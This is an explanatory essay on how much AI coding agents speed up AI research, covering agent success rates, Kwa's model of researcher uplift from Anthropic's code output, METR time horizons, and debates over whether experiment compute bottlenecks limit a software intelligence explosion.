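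An agent with a 46% success rate reduces human time by less than 46%, because a person still has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining and checking take 20 minutes, and the person does the task by hand if the agent fails. The table gives the average human time per task under these assumptions.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speedup |
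|---|---|---|
| 25% | 155 minutes | 1.2 |
| 46% | 117 minutes | 1.5 |
| 79% | 58 minutes | 3.1 |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 6.2 |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 9 |

Most of the gain comes when failures become rare, and after that the time spent explaining tasks and checking work limits further gains. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because researchers usually correct a stuck agent instead of starting over. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention. But the calculation also assumes that people always notice a failure, which is optimistic. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop", and sloppy work that looks finished takes longer to check than work that obviously doesn't run.

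The company also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person must be about 1.7 times as productive. This assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. Where colleagues compete for the same chips, losing 40% of them would reduce output by less than 40%, so the implied gain would be smaller. The question was hypothetical, but the implied 1.7 is well below the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, even though OpenAI's agents had several more months to improve.

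### Where engineering is nearly free and where it is not

The highest numbers come from tests with a fixed goal that a computer can check. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing every correctness check. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

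The figures of 52 and 4 measure how much faster the program runs, so dividing them doesn't show that the AI is 13 times as productive as the researcher. To get a coding speedup from the test, one would have to know how long a person would take to reach 52, which might be weeks or might never happen. The size of the gain also depends on how slow the code was at the start. Engineers at a frontier company have already put a lot of effort into the code for its main training runs, so no AI is going to make that code another 52 times faster.

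METR has a larger set of such tasks, with human results for comparison. It summarizes a model's results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the older version was nearing the upper limit of what it could measure, since the tasks that determined it mostly took people eight hours or less. For the November update, METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

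Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

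For work that resembles these tasks, engineering already takes almost no human time. A person has to specify the goal and wait. An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, but when a computer can check the answer, failure matters little because the agent can try again. In the example above, automatic checking would remove most of the 20 minutes, as well as the risk of accepting bad work.

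Outside such tests, agents' success varies widely by type of work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. This code runs trained models, both for customers and during some kinds of training in which the model must produce answers before it can learn from them.

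That 25% success rate is surprisingly low given the superhuman results on code optimization, since making inference code fast is largely an optimization problem. One likely reason is that Anthropic's test uses a small program that an agent can rewrite, run and time in a loop, while inference code for a frontier model has to work across many machines and alongside a lot of other software. A change that looks faster in isolation may break something that nobody notices until later. Researchers may also give agents only the harder parts of this work, in which case the low success rate would be weak evidence about the agents' ability. Whatever the reason, a company whose experiments depend on new inference code still needs skilled engineers to write or at least supervise it.

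Writing evaluations is another exception. METR asked models to design new tests of AI capabilities, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models can write the code for an evaluation, but they had trouble designing one that researchers would learn something they wanted to know from, and they could not have checked this automatically.

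Deciding what a test should measure could count as engineering, in which case engineering still takes a fair amount of human labor, or as research, in which case the AI's failure was one of judgment.

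## From more code to more research

In July 2026, Kwa built a model to estimate what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies about research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, with 2.5× as a reasonable central estimate. A researcher uplift of 2.5 is as useful as having every researcher work 2.5 times as fast at everything, which is different from having 2.5 times as many researchers.

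### The simplest version of the model

Kwa splits a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest version combines the two with the Cobb-Douglas formula (σ = 1):

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. C and N both start at 1.

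Suppose AI makes coding g times as fast and doesn't help with anything else. A researcher who spends a share s of the week on coding then produces output proportional to (g × s)^β × (1 − s)^(1 − β). Since g only multiplies the whole expression, by g^β, the best choice of s is the same as before AI. The researcher goes on coding for the same share of the week, N stays at 1, and code output rises by a factor M equal to g. Researcher uplift, U, is therefore

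U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The value of 0.5 is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa is quite unsure of it. The result depends heavily on it. Eight times the code gives an uplift of 1.7 if coding used to take a quarter of researchers' time, 2 if it took a third, and 4 if it took two thirds.

### Why substitution hardly matters when M is 8

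Since σ for code and other research work is unknown, Kwa also tried the general CES function. Researchers may now want to change how they divide their time. If code is a good substitute for other work, they should do more coding once it becomes fast. If the two are complements, they should do less, because the other work is holding them back. Assuming they choose the best division both before and after AI arrives, the uplift is

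U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

Code output rises by the hourly speedup times the change in coding time, which works out to

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is public. For any assumed σ, one can solve the two equations for g and U. Kwa's results for M = 8 and β = 0.5 are:

| σ | Researcher uplift | Implied coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding |
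|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | about 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

At σ = 0.5, for example, researchers have cut their coding time from 50% of the week to 17%, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. Most of their gain comes from the hours freed for other work. At σ = 3, they spend almost all their time coding, so they produce eight times the code at only 4.2 times the old speed. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

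This happens because a higher σ has two opposite effects. Researchers get more out of a given coding speedup, since they can move time into the faster activity. But the additional coding time also accounts for part of the eightfold output, so the speedup per hour must have been smaller. Near σ = 1, the net effect on the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

β × (1 − β) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

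The third factor is zero when ln M = 2, at M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. The estimate is robust to σ because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to 7.4, which Kwa calls a "fun mathematical coincidence".

A measured coding speedup would be less informative than measured code output. If g rather than M were known to be 8, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers code output as evidence, because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

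The eightfold increase also limits the possible values of σ. If code and other work were strict complements, a researcher who used to spend half the week on other work could at most double it, even with instantaneous coding, and would have a use for only twice the code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had originally taken at least seven eighths of the week. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, since lower values would require coding more than 23 times as fast and spending less than 17% of the week on it.

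That argument assumes that researchers divide their time well. One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who is confident code cannot replace other research work could instead conclude from the same eightfold increase that researchers are wasting time on code.

### When AI helps less with important code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than changing the main training code. Kwa's second model divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, treats them as complements with σ = 0.5, and assumes the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If AI makes writing low-stakes code 27 times as fast, writing high-stakes code becomes 3 times as fast. Much of the eightfold increase in code is then low-stakes, and the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

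Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, and this part contains an inconsistency. The weights in the formula for the value of code imply that researchers' original split between the two kinds was not the best one unless it was even. The last column of the table is a new calculation, not Kwa's, that uses corrected weights.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Uplift, as published | Uplift, consistent weights |
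|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The correction reverses the order of the rows but barely changes the range, which becomes 2.40 to 2.76. With or without it, the uplift stays above 2 even though high-stakes coding gets only two to four times as fast.

### Wordy code, useless code and coding for fun

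In all of these results, a line of code from 2026 counts the same as a line from before AI. Under the Cobb-Douglas version with β = 0.5, the uplift falls to 2 if only half of the new code counts, and to 1.6 if only a third does.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing M by the central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", lowers it from 8 to 4.4. The two-part model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, or about 1.9 to 2.1 with consistent weights.

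Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of 2, because of when the growth happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so a switch from human to AI style cannot explain most of the later growth. But the code could still get wordier if researchers stop reading it because there is too much of it.

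Commenters on the post thought AI used 25% to 66% more lines than humans for the same functionality, and perhaps twice as many once low-quality tests and instruction files for agents are included. One proposed giving AI models samples of human and AI code, having them delete every line they can without changing what the program does, and comparing how much is left. Anthropic could do this in an afternoon, and it would narrow the range of estimates considerably.

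Concise code can also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long-running agents and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog had included a similar guess that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because people would use it to produce a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that developers at good organizations are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the standard of merged code would have had to drop a lot.

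The model already partly accounts for this, because each additional unit of code is worth less than the one before. In the Cobb-Douglas version, going from one unit of code to two adds 0.41 to research output, while going from seven to eight adds 0.18. A further discount makes sense only if people write more low-value code than that pattern implies.

Kwa also suggests a minimum value for such code. People at METR mostly get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so if they choose to spend an hour on it instead of writing core code by hand, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code. This minimum is too low to support the estimate by itself. If three quarters of Anthropic's code were worth only 4% of ordinary code, M would effectively be 2.2 and the uplift 1.5.

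*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The study also provides some direct evidence on quality. According to a Korean summary by 박정환, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), it compared agents' code with human code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory, and found that engineers deleted or reverted both at the same rate. This is evidence against the view that most of the new code is junk, but it isn't very strong. Engineers have no reason to delete a wordy function that works, and a tool that nobody uses can sit in a codebase for years.

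The model infers the value of code from the time researchers choose to spend on it, so it fails if they choose for other reasons. Kwa lists reasons such as convenience, fun and company policy, and thinks the distortion probably grows as AI gets better. In the worst case, code and other work are strict complements and only a quarter of the eightfold output is useful, so the uplift is at most 2. A commenter added that code counts may encourage people to write more code because they are so visible inside and outside the company. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code.

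Some of the code may be valuable for reasons other than research. A commenter suspected that most of the growth came from products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but do little to improve the next model. Kwa's figure also averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it may not describe researchers in particular.

More code can also take time away from other work, and the model doesn't account for this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached software output. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If reviewing the extra code took up a fifth of the time researchers used to spend on other work, the uplift of 2.83 would fall to about 2.5.

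Kwa considers each of the main objections plausible but thinks only very large effects would bring the uplift below 2. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric.

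Rush's two discounts are modest, but together they are enough to undo the "over 2×" result, so it is less secure than the narrow range in the first table suggests. However, the model also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made other work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, closer to the gain of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

### The same model with 45 times the code

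Kwa's post predates the securities filing's figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average, which 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) also reports. The table is a new calculation that applies Kwa's formulas to M = 45, with β still at 0.5.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Implied coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | about 550 | 4% |
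| 0.7 | 4.9 | about 116 | 19% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 27 | 84% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% |

The earlier estimate was robust because of a coincidence that no longer holds. Near σ = 1, the uplift is now about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8, and its plausible values range from under 4 to over 12.

Every row is hard to believe. A 550-fold speedup would mean finishing a full day's coding in under a minute, including the time to explain the task and check the result. Kwa treated 23 as about the highest reasonable speedup per hour. Staying within that limit at M = 45 requires σ of about 2 or more, which would mean that researchers code nearly all week and get twelve times as much research done. Even the middle row would mean that uplift jumped from 2.8 to 6.7 in a single quarter.

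It is much more likely that the average line of code is worth less than it used to be. With 45 times the output, the Cobb-Douglas version implies that a line is worth about a third of its former value if the uplift is 4, and only one eleventh if the uplift is 2.

The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that commits per engineer had risen 5.1-fold since December 2025. Lines of code per engineer rose about 18-fold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the average commit seems to have become several times as large. If useful code had grown only as fast as commits since late 2025, M would be about 13, and the uplift would be between 3.1 and 4.1 for σ between 0.5 and 2. This range is more believable, although agents can inflate commit counts too.

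Better data on how researchers spend their time would help more than another count of code. At M = 45, the model implies that coding takes 4% of the week if σ is 0.5 and 96% if σ is 2. Even a crude survey could detect that difference. Anthropic has published less specific data so far. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. That adds two hours for someone who used to have ten hours of meetings a week, whereas σ = 0.5 would require moving about 18 hours of a 40-hour week out of coding. The company also tripled in size over the year, which would add meetings with or without AI.

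## How far engineering can make up for scarce experiment compute

A researcher who gets more done with AI will want to run more experiments, but higher productivity doesn't add chips. If engineering were free, a company could still learn more from the same experiment compute by using less of it per run and wasting fewer runs. The biggest disagreement between the bottleneck view and the acceleration view is probably over how far these savings can go.

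A rough formula shows where engineering can help:

useful results = (chip-hours available ÷ chip-hours per run) × share of runs that give a usable answer

Suppose a team has 1,000 chip-hours, each run takes 100, and bugs ruin four runs out of ten, so the team gets six usable results. If engineers double the speed of the code and remove every bug, the team gets 20, or 3.3 times as many. Removing the bugs contributes a factor of only 1.7, and it can't contribute more because no failed runs are left to fix. Any further gain has to come from runs that use fewer chip-hours.

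### Cheaper runs and fewer failures

Faster code is the most direct way to save compute, but every chip has a maximum speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that code running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Experiments probably have more room for speedups than main training runs, because companies have already put far more effort into their main training code, and a week of tuning isn't worthwhile for code that will run once for a day unless the tuning is free. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a large language model by 1%.

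Amdahl's law also applies within a single run. If half of a run's chip time goes to generating answers and half to learning from them, making generation instantaneous would only double the number of runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI would quickly improve the parts of training where checking a change takes little compute, such as the code that generates answers, and progress would then stall on parts where checking takes a lot, such as the model's architecture.

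AI coding agents use some of the chips themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think these agents still account for a small part of research spending, but their share of compute can't grow at that rate for long without taking chips from experiments.

Stopping hopeless runs early could save more compute than writing faster code. If nine out of ten ideas fail and a team can recognize each failure a fifth of the way through its run, testing ten ideas takes 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 full runs instead of ten. The team can then test about 3.6 times as many ideas with the same compute. Agents that watch every run continuously make this practical, and monitoring training runs is already among the work that OpenAI's agents do best. But some methods start badly and win later,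 so deciding how long to wait takes judgment, and a team that stops runs too early will discard good ideas.

Smaller runs could save the most compute. In the month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, teams already scale up only the ideas that do well in tiny and small runs. If a trial with a tenth of the compute were just as informative, a team could run ten times as many.

Some work needs hardly any experiment compute. Developers can improve results without any training by changing the prompts or the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. Fine-tuning uses few chips compared with training a new model. If engineering were free, a company could do much more of this work, but that could not substitute for a better underlying model indefinitely.

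### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies said in March 2024 when asked how much abundant labor would have sped up their past work. Each researcher chose a project that had taken at least a month and imagined that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in labor. The company would have extra chips to run the copies but only its usual, growing supply for experiments and training.

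The interviewers also asked about particular ways to save compute. Most of those answers are about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, while the answers about allocation are about the whole project.

| Researcher | Whole project | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
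| 2 | 2–10× | 1.5–2× | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly far more | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | very large | little |
| 5 | no estimate | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

The researchers considered the same hypothetical company but disagreed about almost everything. Their estimates of the gain from running smaller experiments ranged from 5% to a factor of 10 or more. One said GPU use was already highly optimized, while another expected the largest gain to come from how people and chips are allocated.

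Multiplying one researcher's answers together would be a mistake. Researcher 3's answers multiply to at least 400, but their conservative estimate for the whole project was 8 to 11. Either the gains overlap a great deal, since a run that stops early also wastes less compute on a bug, or the project had other slow parts that these savings would not speed up.

The researchers were just as far apart on the pace of AI progress overall. Researcher 1 expected three years of progress to take two years, and researcher 3 expected 60 years of progress to take three. They also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 thought the first three years of progress would go ten times as fast, but ten years of progress only about three times. Researcher 1 expected the speedup to grow, from 1.5 times over three years of progress to 3 times over 30.

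Free engineering would give a smaller gain than this scenario, because the copies also provide 900 times as many hours of thinking about what to try. The column on bugs comes closest to engineering alone, and its median is 1.5 to 2, though one researcher wanted to count a misguided question as a bug, which better code would not fix.

The interviewees said that large runs lose little time to bugs because people find most of them at small scale first. Small experiments usually cost more in coding time than in chip time. If engineering were free, labs would therefore run many more small experiments but save much less on the large ones, which use most of the compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is an exception because bugs are more common there.

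Five people are too few for a meaningful average, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. None of them had worked with coding agents like those of 2026. But most of them said that even with 900 times the labor, the main constraint would be the time and compute needed for experiments.

### Effects that appear only at large scale

One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested only models the size of GPT-2 could have concluded that the method was useless, even if its code was perfect.

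Small experiments may generally understate the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over three years, those rates would compound to a 3.4-fold gain in small models and a 16-fold gain in the largest ones, so small experiments would have missed most of the benefit.

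If only large trials are informative, the scarce input is the number of them a company has the compute to run. Forecasters call these trials near-frontier experiments. Suppose each one takes 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run, and all its experiments together get half as much compute as that run. The company can then run 50. If experiment compute and the largest training run both grow fourfold, the number is still 50. More efficient software doesn't raise it either, as long as the company uses the same efficiency gain to improve its main model.

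The number of near-frontier experiments that companies can run may even be shrinking. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If experiment compute grows in line with the chip supply, companies can run between a sixth and a third fewer of these experiments each year.

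Engineering can still help by improving extrapolation from small experiments to large ones. If code took no labor to write, a team could easily test every idea at five sizes and fit a curve through the results. Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their model as a factor x. If a company can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of its largest one, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run 1,000 times as many informative experiments as they could at full size. Raising x from 100 to 1,000 would be as good as having ten times the experiment compute. But better engineering can't reveal an effect in a small model if the effect exists only in larger ones.

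### What companies' past spending implies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ between labor and compute from how AI companies had responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs uses more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

compute per employee ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 0.5 will use 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and one with σ = 2 will use 100 times as much.

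The data run through 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those ranges add up to only 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee by even more. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

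A second version of the model uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of the raw amount of compute, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labor and experiments would be strict complements.

A simplified example shows how the same data can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then takes 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, instead of relying more on its staff, so σ is 0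 when measured in near-frontier experiments.

The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, which can't be determined from the spending data. In the online discussion of their work, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the second version if they had to. They reasoned that if the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. They added that this reasoning is far from conclusive, since adding that variable can worsen the bias if both versions are wrong.

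The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is not much evidence for it.

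Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. This puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although research and training may be defined differently in the two estimates. A reader of the study also calculated that its method implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that an undercount does not bias σ if it is unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should lower confidence in the results.

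Other readers questioned whether AI companies minimize costs as the method requires. One guessed that Anthropic would gain 50% more output from doubling its researchers and 18% more from doubling its chips. A company that minimized its costs would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. If the guess roughly holds for OpenAI too, its ratio of salaries to research compute is about 3.5 times lower than the cost-minimizing ratio. Pay in shares, the difficulty of training new staff quickly and special deals with cloud providers could each explain such a gap, and all three changed between 2014 and 2024.

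Readers also pointed out that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips, so the price of an experiment fell faster than the price of compute. Correcting for this brings the first estimate closer to 1. In the simplified example, if software also became ten times as efficient, effective compute per researcher would rise 1,000-fold and its price would fall 100-fold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2.

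Other robustness checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, did not change the basic pattern. But four companies are a very small sample. After allowing for errors in the data, Whitfill and Wu put the standard error of the second estimate at 0.42, so even a σ of 0.7 is within two standard errors. In a 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they described the earlier findings as inconclusive.

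Neither number directly measures what free engineering would do. The headcounts include everyone from researchers to product staff, so "labor" includes judgment. A σ of 2.58 would mean that more people of all kinds can replace chips, which is easier than replacing them with better code alone. The data also treat all employees as equally fast and skilled. A company that can't replace chips by hiring might still be able to if its existing staff worked much faster.

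### The estimate from manufacturing

The debate over whether AI could set off runaway improvement by researching better AI on a fixed supply of chips relied on estimates of σ from other industries before anyone had estimated it for AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used one from American manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. With that value, Epoch AI argued, improvement would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

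Epoch AI had two other reasons to expect a bottleneck. First, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, at three to four times a year each. That is consistent with experiments driving progress, but it doesn't show how well labor could replace them. Second, decades of better programming tools had not caused an explosion of scientific progress. But programming still took work with those tools, and scientists in most fields spend much less of their time on it than AI researchers do. Epoch AI called the evidence low-quality and said there was no good estimate of σ for AI research.

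The manufacturing figure is uncertain even for manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from later work by the same economists and notes that this range applies to traditional capital, not AI.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates how much such values of σ would limit the speed of software progress. With equal weight on labor and compute, a σ of 0.71 implies that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. The table's last column gives Davidson's ceilings, and the other columns apply the same CES function to smaller increases in labor.

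| σ | 2.5× the labor | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts even one below 30, and so guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1. These estimates rest on a list of things that abundant labor could do, drawn up partly in conversations with AI researchers. Several are engineering, such as running smaller experiments, stopping runs early and optimizing every part of the code. Others, such as coming up with much better ideas for new algorithms, require judgment that abundant engineering labor would not provide. The ceiling for engineering alone could therefore be much lower than Davidson's ceiling for all research labor.

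Davidson has stronger objections to using the manufacturing estimate at all. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying it to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or smarter. And AI researchers can test an idea on a model a thousandth the size, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

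Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need years to reorganize production around an input that has become cheaper. Davidson suggests that AI researchers that think very fast could reorganize in days or weeks. Coding agents under human direction would probably take longer, since people would have to decide how to reorganize.

Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, such as small experiments, better data or better software around the model, and that a company needs only one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. This again means moving to the work where AI helps most, and it has the same limit, because progress by one route can't always replace progress by another.

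For smaller increases in labor, the dispute over σ hardly matters. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive. Putting that into the formula gives a speedup of 1.5 or 1.6 for every σ in the table. The choice of σ makes a large difference only once labor has grown about a hundredfold. Within the range Davidson favors, a thousandfold increase gives a speedup of 10 to 32.

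### The abacus and the growth of compute since 2012

Ryan Greenblatt thought that even Davidson gave the formula too much weight. Greenblatt imagined a world with the same chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median AI company employee but thinks ten times slower. Bob could use the same σ to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as he does. But today's companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

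In another version, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. They could use the formula to conclude that modern chips would speed up progress only about fourfold, which is absurd. Greenblatt argues that the formula gives a low ceiling only if labor and compute happen to be in balance at the start. Anyone who uses it therefore has to show that the two are in balance today.

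Davidson replied that researchers and chips are roughly in balance. Companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers complain that they don't have enough chips, so more of either would help. Researchers wouldn't complain if they already had more chips than they could use, and a company with very little computing power wouldn't pay much for another researcher.

Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current boom, while labor grew by only three or four. If σ were as low as in manufacturing, there should have been a point during this uneven growth when adding more of one barely helped. Suppose that labor and compute are in balance today, and that in 2012 the field had a thousandth of today's labor and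 a hundred-millionth of today's compute. With a σ of 0.71, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%, which few people who remember that period would believe.

A low σ also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have spent a larger share. Davidson called this argument compelling and took it as further evidence that σ is above 0.83.

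The bottleneck view still holds in a different form if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Training runs grew about as fast as the supply of compute or faster, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run stayed about the same or fell. Companies would then have to keep increasing their spending on compute just to prevent that number from shrinking, as they have in fact done. Davidson roughly guesses that effective labor grew only about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. If labor and experiments were in balance at the start, and σ is 0.71, another doubling of labor would now speed up progress by about 20%. Additional labor would therefore still help, but less than it did at the start, which roughly matches what companies experience.

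This version also has a problem with the historical record. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments worldwide fell significantly over ten years in which algorithms kept improving quickly. If progress strictly required such experiments, it should have slowed. More labor may have made up for the loss, which would mean labor can replace experiments to some extent. Or part of the gain may have come from larger scale, as it did with the Transformer.

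Greenblatt also suggested that a company could stop working at the frontier and design its methods for a training run with a thousandth of the compute available to it. It could then run many experiments nearly as large as that run. Greenblatt estimated that the company would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover if research went much faster at the smaller scale. Davidson found the strategy plausible but doubted that it would always work, because small models may be too weak to show whether a method such as reasoning or tool use works.

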